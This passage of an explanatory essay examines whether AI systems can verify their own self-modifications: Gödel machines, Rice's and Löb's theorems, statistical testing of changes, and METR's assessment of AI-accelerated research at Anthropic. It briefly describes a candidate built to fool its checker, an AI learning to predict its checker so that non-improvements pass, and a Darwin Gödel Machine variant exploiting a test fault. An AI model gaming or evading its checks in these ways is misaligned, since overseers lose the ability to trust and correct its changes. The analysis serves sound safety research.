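A small model that Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues fitted with adapters scored 73.78%, while GPT-5.2, a far larger general model, scored 96.09% with only written instructions. GPT-5.2's score is inflated because it also wrote the reference answers, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The small model, however, runs on a laptop without an internet connection, and each additional task needs a file of only 23 megabytes. An assistant that sorts thousands of letters a day may therefore do well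 to make itself a small module for routine letters and send difficult ones to the larger model.

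## Proving that a change is an improvement

The assistant can test a new module for routine letters on a thousand old ones before using it, but the next letter may be unlike any of them. A proof could cover every future letter, just as a proof in geometry covers every triangle. The fourth premise of the argument for self-modification is that an AI can tell a good change from a bad one. A system that could prove its changes good would satisfy this premise without relying on a judge that might share its faults.

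### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed such a system on paper. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Usually this means the total reward the machine can expect in the rest of its life:

u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)],

where t is the present time step, T is the last one and r(t) is the reward at step t. E stands for the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability.

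The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method, and the other searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms about the machine and its surroundings. Some axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory, what resources each computation uses and which events bring a reward. Others state the laws of arithmetic and probability, and whatever the designers know about the environment. The axioms also include the machine's own initial program. A program can include its own text without circularity by storing a template of that text with a gap in it, then filling the gap with the template to rebuild the whole text.

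The machine then works as follows.

1. It runs many short programs that write proofs. They can add only an axiom, a fact read from the machine's memory, or a line that follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference, so they can't write an invalid proof.
2. Such a program can also write a candidate for the rewrite, called switchprog.
3. The machine checks whether the last line of the proof is a "target theorem", which states that running switchprog at a certain time gives higher utility than not running it.
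4. If so, and if that time has not passed, the machine changes a single bit, the switchbit, from 0 to 1 and hands control to switchprog. The new program can overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that each such change is "globally optimal" in the sense that the target theorem compares running switchprog now with continuing to search, which may lead to a better rewrite later. Suppose a rewrite would speed up the machine by 1% but permanently use half its memory. If the machine would probably find a much better use for that memory soon, waiting has the higher expected utility, so the machine can't prove the target theorem as long as its axioms are correct.

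A change is optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial proof searcher. A far better program may exist that the searcher would never find. An optimal change also does not necessarily make the machine more intelligent. In an environment where repeating one simple action as fast as possible brings the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time.

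### Why no practical version exists

Finding the proofs could take far too long. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives longer proof-writing programs a smaller share of the running time. In a language with 10 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of 1 in 10²⁰. If it needs a thousand steps to write its proof, the search may take around 10²³ steps, or more than three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber calls this searcher optimal in the usual computer science sense, which ignores constant factors, but the constant factor here is 10²⁰. The machine may replace the searcher with a faster one, but only after the slow searcher finds a proof that this would be useful.

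A language model could guess promising proofs much faster than this, as the proof of Fermat's theorem suggests, but it would still need something precise to prove. The best edit that Fan and colleagues' model made to itself raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 layers. To prove that this edit raises expected utility, the model would need axioms about the problems it will face, and would then have to derive how 27 billion weights respond to them. The obvious way to find out how a network responds to a problem is to run it, but that would be a test rather than a proof.

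In response to doubts about using proofs in an uncertain world, Schmidhuber says designers can add axioms for probability and expected reward. These axioms let the machine reason correctly from what the designers know, but they don't supply the missing knowledge. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) observe in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that practical systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, have replaced proofs with statistical estimates and benchmark scores.

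Even with unlimited time, the machine would overlook some improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a consistent formal system includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, then the system cannot prove every true statement that it can express. Some of the unprovable truths may be statements that a rewrite is useful.

### Rice's theorem

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits every method of checking programs, including methods other than proof that might recognise improvements a Gödel machine misses. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, rather than of their text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can determine in finite time, for every program, whether it has the property. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it ever pays a bill, although it is easy to check whether a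 program's text contains the word "pay".

The reason is the same one that prevents any procedure from recognising every pair of equivalent programs. If a program runs a harmless calculation and then pays a bill, it pays if and only if the calculation finishes, and no procedure can always determine whether a calculation will finish.

Whether a new program is better than the present one also depends on what it does, so no checker can recognise a better program in every case. The theorem still allows a checker that is right about most programs, or one that is never wrong but sometimes answers "don't know".

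### A candidate that defeats its checker

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to a system that proposes changes to itself and a checker that accepts or rejects them. They require the checker to always reach a decision, never accept a change that is not an improvement, and never reject one that is. Rejecting everything meets the second requirement and accepting everything meets the third, but Moser and colleagues prove that no checker can meet all three.

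The proof uses a simple measure of quality. A program scores 1 if it finishes and outputs 1 when given the input 0; otherwise it scores 0. The current program, p, outputs 0 and so scores 0. The proposed replacement, q, contains a copy of the checker and can rebuild its own text in the way described above. When q runs, it uses this copy to determine whether the checker would accept q as a replacement for p, then outputs 0 if so and 1 if not.

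If the checker accepts q, q scores 0 and is no improvement on p, so the checker is wrong. If it rejects q, it is also wrong, because q scores 1 and is an improvement. As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, the result for a fixed p is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, but their proof also shows how to build, for any given checker, a candidate that it misjudges.

A weaker requirement is that a program search a list of proposals and return one improvement if the list contains any. The same trick defeats this searcher, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Suppose the list is q followed by endless copies of p, where q outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise. If the searcher picks q, then q is no better than p. If it picks p or nothing, it has missed the only improvement on the list.

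Making the checker random doesn't help. If a random checker always finishes and is wrong at most a third of the time on every input, an ordinary program could work through all its possible coin tosses and take the majority verdict. That program would always be right, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the checker's code secret makes it harder for an AI to build a candidate that the checker misjudges, but such a candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover a checker that consults a person, because a person's judgement is not a fixed program, but the person may still be wrong.

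### Limiting the time and the number of proposals

The proof requires programs that may run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues therefore redefine the score so that a program must output 1 within T steps. They also fix the number of proposals and limit the time for generating each one. A searcher can then run the current program and every proposal for T steps and return the first proposal that scores higher. This search always finishes, returns only programs that score higher, and finds one whenever the proposals include one.

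The self-referential candidate now fails. It has to run the searcher inside itself, and the searcher runs each program it tests for up to T steps. The candidate can't finish this within its own T steps, so it scores 0 and the searcher correctly ignores it.

The guarantee applies only to the limited score, and a system can satisfy it at every step while getting worse. Suppose a program solves all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit. Its limited score is 0 and its true score is 10. A new version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and fails the tenth. The searcher accepts this version because the limited score rises to 1, although the true score falls to 9. After five such changes, both scores are 5. This decline can happen without cheating and without any program referring to itself. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the test with a longer time limit,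 which would reveal the loss.

If a Gödel machine's axioms are true, every change it accepts is an improvement by its own measure, but it must miss infinitely many other improvements. A program can list everything the axioms prove, by working through all possible proofs, but no program can list all the improvements. This is because some improvements replace a program that never gives an answer, and watching that program for any length of time can't show that it never will. If the machine missed only a finite number of improvements, a programmer could add them to the list of provable ones and get a complete list, which is impossible.

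### Exact checking in a small language

A system can get a complete guarantee that a program meets its specification by writing only programs that can be tested on every possible input. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) uses programs that combine eight yes-or-no inputs through seven gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. A checker can compare any of the 2,187 possible programs with its specification on all 256 input combinations, so the checker's verdict is always correct.

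Trying the programs in turn took 1,094 checks on average, while a search that used each failed check to rule out other candidates took about ten. Both searches could solve the same tasks, so switching to the second would make a system faster without enabling it to do anything new. When Lu allowed changes only to the four gates next to the inputs, just 81 tasks were solvable, whatever the search method. Lu also proved that one particular task could be solved only without this restriction.

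This kind of checking soon requires too much computation, since 64 inputs would have about 18 billion billion combinations. Most of the assistant's work also cannot be specified as a table of right answers.

### Löb's theorem

Even a system that has overcome these difficulties and acts only on what it can prove faces a separate problem when it tries to hand over to a successor that works the same way.

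Let T be a formal theory, a set of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. T can express statements about its own proofs, since a proof is a string of symbols and arithmetic can encode strings as numbers. Anyone who relies on T believes that what T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed how little of this belief T itself can prove. For any statement φ,

if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ.

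T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if it can prove φ. When φ is "0 = 1", this conditional amounts to the claim that T never proves 0 = 1, which means that T is consistent. So if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then φ." Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves that it proves L, because it can verify any particular proof, and from these two results it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if T proves L, then T proves φ. Now assume T also proves that if T proves φ, then φ. Combining the two, T proves that if T proves L, then φ. This statement is L, so T proves L and therefore φ.

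### Trusting a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) consider agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. They call these agents "tiling" because they repeat like tiles in a pattern. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the most straightforward design. Suppose the household assistant must never overdraw the bank account.

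1. The assistant makes a payment only if it has proved in T that the payment is safe.
2. It designs a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory T, but finds proofs faster.
3. By its own rule, it may hand over only if it can prove in T that every payment the successor makes will be safe.
4. It can't work out all these payments in advance. It knows only that the successor will have proved in T that each one is safe.
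5. It therefore needs to prove in T, for every possible payment, that if T proves the payment safe, then it is safe.
6. By Löb's theorem, T could then prove that every possible payment is safe.
7. But some payments are larger than the balance, and T can prove that these are unsafe. If T is consistent, the proof needed in step 5 does not exist, and the assistant must reject the successor.

The successor is no more reckless than the assistant, because both act on T's proofs. The assistant would have the same difficulty approving a plan to leave its program unchanged and act on T's proofs tomorrow, because its future self is also a successor.

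The problem could affect a Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber points out that a proof in favour of one rewrite must account for all the later rewrites it leads to. But if the machine's only information about those rewrites is that they will come with proofs, it has to rely on proofs it has not yet found. Limiting the length of proofs does not solve the problem in general, because versions of Löb's theorem also hold for reasoners with limited time and memory.

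### Weaker successors and other ways out

A theory can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. Let T₁ be T with the extra axiom that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An assistant that uses T₅ can approve a successor that uses T₄, which can approve one that uses T₃. The fifth successor uses plain T and can't approve another. Each successor can also prove less than the one before, although the change was meant to improve its reasoning. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand replacements, but the designers would have to choose the number in advance.

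The simplest alternative is to keep the old checker. Löb's theorem prevents the assistant from trusting all of T's proofs in advance, but not from checking each proof as it arrives. If the successor has to submit a proof with every payment, the old checker can verify the proof and reach the same conclusion. Proof assistants already work this way. The drawback is that the system can never replace the checker.

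In another proposal, parametric polymorphism, the agent reasons with some theory Tₖ without ever learning the value of k, and each handover lowers k by one. A commenter on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that such an agent can always approve another like itself because it never discovers that k has run out. However, its guarantees hold only if k was large enough to begin with.

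Complete trust in one's successors can also cause harm. Suppose the assistant has to pay a bill at some point, and each version can leave this to the next. The current version reasons that its successor will delay payment only after proving that the bill will eventually be paid, and concludes that it can safely delay too. If every version reasons this way, no version ever pays the bill.

#### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

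A different approach gives up certainty. According to MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a loophole in a related theorem of Alfred Tarski, which states that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for all its own sentences. The obstacle is the sentence "This sentence is not true." Christiano and his co-authors replace truth with a function P, which gives each sentence a probability and can itself appear in sentences. They require that, for any fractions a and b,

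if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

For example, if the system gives φ a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, it is certain that it does so.

A system that knew its own probabilities exactly would contradict itself about the sentence "The probability of this sentence is below 0.3." If it gave the sentence a probability below 0.3, it would know that the sentence was true and give it probability 1. If it gave 0.3 or more, it would know that the sentence was false and give it probability 0. Christiano and his co-authors avoid this by leaving the system very slightly uncertain about its own probabilities. It gives the sentence a probability of exactly 0.3, and is certain that this value lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower range around 0.3. It is unsure only whether the value is slightly below 0.3, and gives that a probability of 0.3.

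They proved that such a P exists, but did not show how to compute it or that an agent could use it to approve a successor. A later paper, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, shows that a system of this kind must give probability zero to the claim that its own probabilities are coherent and also satisfy a version of the principle. The old obstacle seems to have returned in another form, since a system with no confidence that its reasoning has these properties has little basis for trusting a successor that reasons the same way.

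*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that such a system assigns probability 1 to the claim that arithmetic contains "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (1, 2, 3 and so on). The example suggests why. If the sentence is true, its probability is below 0.3 by less than any ordinary fraction, and one divided by that difference is larger than any ordinary number.

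#### Expecting a successor to do well

An agent can also decide whether to hand over to a successor by maximising expected utility, without requiring a proof. The assistant might estimate that it misjudges one payment in 1,000 and that its successor would misjudge one in 10,000, and so prefer the successor. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle from Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show when such agents would preserve their own design. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results on this question for several idealised versions of expected-utility reasoning.

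Trusting a successor without proof that it will never make a mistake is probably the most realistic option, because people already trust colleagues and machines this way. But the assistant still has to estimate its own error rate and its successor's. If the assistant's judgement is biased, its estimate of the successor may be biased too.

### How much the theorems matter in practice

Moser and colleagues say that their results do not rule out self-improvement, or useful checkers in restricted settings. Their theorem shows only that every checker fails on some candidate, and an ordinary proposal for a better file editor doesn't contain a copy of the program that will judge it. The construction becomes more relevant if an AI can learn to predict its checker, for example from a long record of past decisions. It could then produce changes that pass the checker without being improvements, and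 no automatic checker can guard against every such change. In most current systems, however, a limited set of test problems or a biased judge is a more immediate cause of error than undecidability.

A finite number of tests can guarantee correct behaviour on every input if the tester already knows enough about the problem. Lu gives an example in a second paper, *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026). A hidden rule uses some of the last three binary digits of a whole number, and its output is 1 if an odd number of the digits it uses are 1s. Testing the rule on 1, 2 and 4 reveals which digits it uses, and so determines its output for every number. Testing it on 3, 5 and 6 instead would not be enough, because the third output always follows from the first two. The guarantee depends on knowing the form of the rule in advance, and Lu proves that no general procedure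 can extract such knowledge from arbitrary programs.

Proof is therefore most useful for the kind of improvement Sotala begins with, replacing a procedure with a faster one. The assistant could prove, without any axioms about the outside world, that a new way of sorting its letters always gives the same result as the old one and takes fewer steps. It can't prove in this way that a new estimate of repair times is less biased than the old one, because that depends on how long repairs actually take.

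## Testing changes, and whether the gains add up

The assistant can still check whether its new repair estimates are closer to old bills than its previous estimates were. This test needs no axioms. But a change can look like an improvement by chance, and the more changes a system tries, the more likely it is that at least one will.

### The best of a hundred useless changes

Take a system that solves exactly half of all problems of some kind, and assume it knows this. It tries 100 changes to itself, all of them useless, and tests each on 200 problems. The true success rate stays at 50%, but the scores vary by luck. The standard error of each score is

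√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or about 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. The best-looking change therefore scores about 59%, and a system that adopts it will record a gain of 9 points that does not exist.

With 10 useless changes, the false gain would be about 5.4 points, and with 1,000 it would be about 11.5. Checking each change for statistical significance does not solve the problem, because about five of the hundred useless changes would still pass at the usual 5% threshold.

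Luck can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 100 changes raises the success rate to 55%, it will score highest only about one time in six, because some useless change usually does better by chance. With 2,000 problems for each change, the real improvement would score highest about 96% of the time, but the system would need to produce 200,000 answers instead of 20,000.

### Fresh problems and paired tests

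To find out whether a winning change helps, the system can test it again on held-out problems, which played no part in choosing it. On 200 fresh problems, a useless change that scored 59% should score about 50%. It may still get 53% by luck, but selection no longer inflates its score. This works only if the system uses the held-out problems once. If it retests its ten best changes on them and keeps the highest scorer, it is selecting again, and the best of ten useless changes will look about 5 points better than it is.

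In practice, a system usually has to measure its current success rate too. If it tests the old version on 200 problems and the new one on another 200, both scores vary by chance, and the standard error of the difference is 5 points. Paired tests, such as those Fan and colleagues' model used on its own weights, give both versions the same problems. If the new version solves 14 problems that the old one got wrong and fails on 6 that the old one got right, the other 180 results cancel out, and the gain is 4 points with a standard error of about 2.2. Separate sets of problems would have to be about five times as large to give the same precision.

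Pairing reduces noise, but a useless change can still look like an improvement by chance. If each of 100 useless changes alters 20 answers at random, the best of them will appear to gain about 5.5 points. A careful system therefore chooses a change with paired tests and then confirms it on fresh problems.

### Wearing out a test

Many systems use the same benchmark round after round. They may then overfit, getting better at those particular problems without getting better at others of the same kind. Some of this is luck of the sort just described, but a system can also pick up real regularities that hold only in the test. For example, the assistant may have a thousand old letters for testing, including 40 from a dentist who wrote only about unpaid bills. A rule that marks every letter from the dentist as urgent raises the score, but it fails when the dentist starts sending a newsletter. The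 assistant can find this rule from the rising score alone, without seeing the right answers.

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a way to keep held-out data reliable for more tests. A separate program compares the system's scores on its practice problems and on the held-out ones. If the two are close, the program reveals only the practice score. Otherwise it reveals the held-out score with random noise added. The system therefore learns very little about the held-out problems unless it is already overfitting.

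Overfitting can be milder than this reasoning suggests. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. Existing models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. The team concluded that the new images were probably harder and that years of reusing the old test had done little harm. However, people had chosen the changes that went into those models, usually for reasons beyond one score. A program that searches for whatever raises its score may also find a fault in the test, as one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

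### Harms that appear rarely or slowly

A change might make the assistant delete one letter in a thousand unread. A test on 200 letters would miss this fault 82% of the time. In a household that receives 40 letters a day, the assistant would delete one unread about every 25 days. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault even once, the assistant would have to test about 3,000 letters. In general, if *n* independent trials show no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. Ruling out a harm that occurs once in a million letters would take about three million trials.

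Small losses can also accumulate unnoticed. If each change lowers the system's score on some skill by half a point, a test with a standard error of 2 points is unlikely to detect each loss, but after 20 changes the score will have fallen by 10 points. The system can catch this by comparing each new version with the original as well as with its immediate predecessor, provided it has a test for that skill.

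Other harms take time to develop. An assistant that puts off answering every difficult letter looks efficient for a week, but reminders about the unanswered letters arrive a month later. Extra computing power cannot shorten a test for this kind of harm unless the system can simulate the people who send the reminders.

### What testing costs

Writing a change can take far less work than testing it. The edit that Fan and colleagues' model made at layer 8 is one short formula, but measuring its small gain took nearly 4,000 answers from the edited network, or up to 64 million tokens.

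Smaller gains take more test problems to confirm. If a change alters a tenth of the answers and brings a true gain of 1 point, a paired test needs about 6,200 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A gain of half a point needs about 25,000. If halving the gain also halves the number of altered answers, the number of problems needed roughly doubles instead of quadrupling.

Testing in stages reduces the number of answers needed. With 100 changes, one of which is a real improvement of 5 points, the system could test each change on 200 problems and retest only the best 30 on 2,000 fresh ones. This takes 80,000 answers instead of 200,000, but the first stage will discard the real improvement about one time in five. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests new agents in stages, which carries a similar risk.

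These figures include only the answers. Each test of a change to how a network learns also requires a training run, which can cost much more than the answers.

### Who checks the changes

Chen, Wang and Qu's July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers found that in nearly all of them, an automatic signal, such as a set of tests, scores each change, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy. The survey found few systems that create, check and apply their own changes without human review, and even fewer that also rewrite their own definition of "better".

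The survey covers published research, so it includes work inside AI companies only when they publish it. One person corrected the automatic sorting of papers into categories, so the exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern. Chen and his co-authors also note that their categories record who checks a change against a standard, but not whether anyone checks that the standard is still right. For example, a household might care more about privacy after a burglary, while the assistant keeps optimising for speed.

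A September 2026 survey by Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues considers how well AI systems' improvements to themselves accumulate. They conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making the next ones. They do not think the evidence shows that any system reliably accelerates its own improvement.

### The arithmetic of repeated gains

Chalmers's example of gains that halve each time also works with points. If the first change brings 10 points, the total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20. More generally, if the first gain is *a* and each gain is *r* times the last, the total after *n* changes is

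a(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

When *r* is below 1, the total approaches a/(1 − r). When *r* is 1, the gains are constant and the total, *na*, grows linearly. When *r* is above 1, the total accelerates. The table shows totals for a first gain of 10 points.

| Each gain compared with the last | After 5 changes | After 10 | After 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 19.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20 |
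| 10% smaller | 41.0 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 100 |
| The same size | 50 | 100 | 200 | None |
| 10% larger | 61.1 | 159.4 | 572.7 | None |

After five changes, the totals in the last three rows are still fairly close, although one has a ceiling and another is accelerating. With a standard error of several points on each measurement, a short series of changes cannot reliably distinguish them.

The total gain from a series of changes can grow without limit even if each change adds less than the one before. For example, if the *n*th gain is 10/*n*, the gains are 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and so on, and their total eventually passes any number. The total grows very slowly, though, reaching about 52 after 100 changes and 75 after 1,000.

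All this requires a scale without a maximum. On a test scored out of 100%, gains must shrink as the score approaches the top, however fast the system is improving. A benchmark that a system has nearly mastered therefore can't show whether the system's self-improvement is slowing.

### Whether a change improves the improver

The ratio *r* of each gain to the one before it depends on two opposing effects. A change may make the system better at finding further changes, but the easy ones tend to be found first. If the first change gains 10 points, each change makes the system 5% better at improving itself, and each remaining opportunity is worth 10% less than the last, then *r* is 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, and the total gain levels off at about 182 points. If each change instead makes the system 20% better at improving itself, *r* is 1.08 and each gain is larger than the last.

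The Darwin Gödel Machine's control runs suggest that a system can get better at finding further changes. Fan and colleagues' separate sessions could not show this.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that large gains can continue only if the set of changes a system can reach keeps growing. If that set stays fixed, quality has a ceiling and the gains must shrink towards zero. They suggest that a system can enlarge the set without changing its weights. For example, an agent might write a script that runs tests in isolation, then use it to check repairs it previously could not check. They also assume that the unchanged model sets a final ceiling, because some problems would remain beyond it whatever scaffold it built.

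Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had a coding agent revise its work four times on each of 55 repair tasks, and the gain from each extra round shrank towards zero. But the tasks still unsolved were also fewer and harder. In 401 real programming sessions, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved version to the next. The same happened in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, so the decline does not show that AI agents had run out of reachable changes. Testing the hypothesis would mean keeping the model fixed, adding abilities to the scaffold one at a time and measuring the gains. The researchers describe this experiment but did not run it.

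Adding more copies of an agent may not help much. Picking the best of several agents' answers reaches the best agent's limit sooner but does not raise that limit. A majority vote could do better than the best agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the 30 agents built on one family of models failed. Judges that share a bias present the same problem.

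### Experiments that take time

A system may also get much better at designing changes and still have to wait for the results. Suppose a new training method takes eight weeks to devise and program, and another two weeks to test in a training run. If AI does the devising and programming ten times as fast, the whole cycle drops from 10 weeks to 2.8, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if that work took no time, the test would still take two weeks, so the cycle could never be more than five times as fast.

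A cleverer system could make faster progress with the same computers by choosing experiments that are more likely to succeed, learning more from small ones, or finding ways to train networks faster. More computers would let it run several experiments at once, but not when one depends on the result of another. How far the gains add up therefore depends partly on computing power, which a system can't increase just by rewriting its code.

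### One theory or many tricks

Sotala thought that progress might be slow if there is no compact theory of intelligence. If there is one, a system that discovered it could improve its reasoning about plumbing, law and program code with a single change. If intelligence is instead a large collection of tricks, each discovery helps with only a few problems. The system would have to find and test thousands of small improvements, which need the most testing to confirm.

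The changes that systems have found to make to themselves so far look more like tricks: a better file editor, a second check on solutions, a setting that makes old text fade faster. But these systems had fixed weights or no access to training, which limited what they could change, so their results are weak evidence about what else there is to find.

Sutton's history of AI suggests a third possibility, in which a fairly simple learning procedure produces a network too complex for anyone to explain. Then one change to the procedure might improve many abilities at once, as a compact theory would. The system would still have to train a large new network to find out whether the change worked, so the time experiments take would matter a great deal.

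### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether gains add up at a large scale comes from the AI company Anthropic. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The central figure, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

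According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thinks the pace on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled, though the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7. METR's estimate is higher because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that share uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would now be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. Staff said AI sped up research mainly by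 assisting people.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make checking harder, but argues that the details could show other companies how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the research but finds it hard to say by how much.

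This uncertainty matters for any rule that depends on a threshold. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. A measurement with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

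#### Why twelve times the productivity is not twelve times the progress

In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers very little weight because respondents had put little effort into them and because individual productivity doesn't measure the company's overall pace. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, its question framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

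The two figures can both be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the company's work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the company would move about twice as fast overall. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* draws a similar distinction for an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, arguing that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also concedes that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

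#### Faster, or still accelerating

The figure of 1.9 compares the rates of progress before and after October 2025. The same ratio could result from a one-time shift to a faster, steady rate, with gains that are larger than before but constant (*r* = 1), or from progress that is still speeding up, with gains that keep growing.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 on three of four measures of AI capability. Two straight lines fitted those three best, a steeper one for reasoning models and a shallower one for other models. Curves that keep getting steeper also fitted individual measures well, so Epoch could not determine the exact growth rate. But a single invention, training models to reason at length, could explain much of the acceleration even if AI did nothing to speed up its own development.

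In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes METR's results as a sign that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. This view has some support, because METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in that finding, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The extrapolation also assumes that the pace will keep rising, which a single ratio of two rates can't establish.

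#### What the index may miss

METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration, because its index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, if automating more research tasks speeds up progress again. When Anthropic announced an earlier model, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that the company optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks. Such company-wide overfitting would make progress look faster on Anthropic's index than on an independent one.

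In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and so exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. His criticism applies only indirectly to METR's figure, because he had little comparable data from Anthropic.

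METR's own later tests support part of his criticism. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. A self-modifying system needs this skill when correcting a fault that no existing benchmark measures.

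### A company is not a single system

People and many copies of several models do Anthropic's research together, using large data centres. Anthropic's engineers direct and review much of the code that Claude writes, and people remain in control of the research. A model that helps to build its successor does not decide alone what that successor will be. This is AI-assisted research, and it becomes full self-modification only as the AI takes over the decisions about what to change and whether to keep the change.

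This distinction matters for Sotala's claim about a mind that corrects its own reasoning, but not for Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, since a company whose models speed up the design of better models could also produce one. A household assistant with permission to edit its own files has no researchers to suggest experiments and no data centre to run them in, so a doubling of the pace at Anthropic is poor evidence of how much the assistant could improve by itself.

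## Changes that alter the system's goals

The fifth premise of the argument is that an AI's goals survive the change. If the household assistant improves its estimate of how often a late payment leads to a fine, its concern for its user's money should stay the same. In an ordinary program, an engineer can store the estimate and the goal in separate files and change one without touching the other. A trained network has no such division, because the same weights affect its beliefs, reasoning and preferences, and training adjusts any of them if doing so reduces the error.

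### How a better estimate can change a preference

Suppose the assistant pays a bill early whenever p × c is greater than 1, where p is its estimate of the chance of a fine and c is how much a fine matters to it. It starts with p = 0.2 and c = 10, so the product is 2 and it pays early. In fact, only one late payment in 20 leads to a fine, so it should wait. Training on past bills could correct this by lowering p to 0.05, which reduces the product to 0.5. Training could also leave p at 0.2 and lower c to 2.5, which gives the same product and the same decisions on all those bills.

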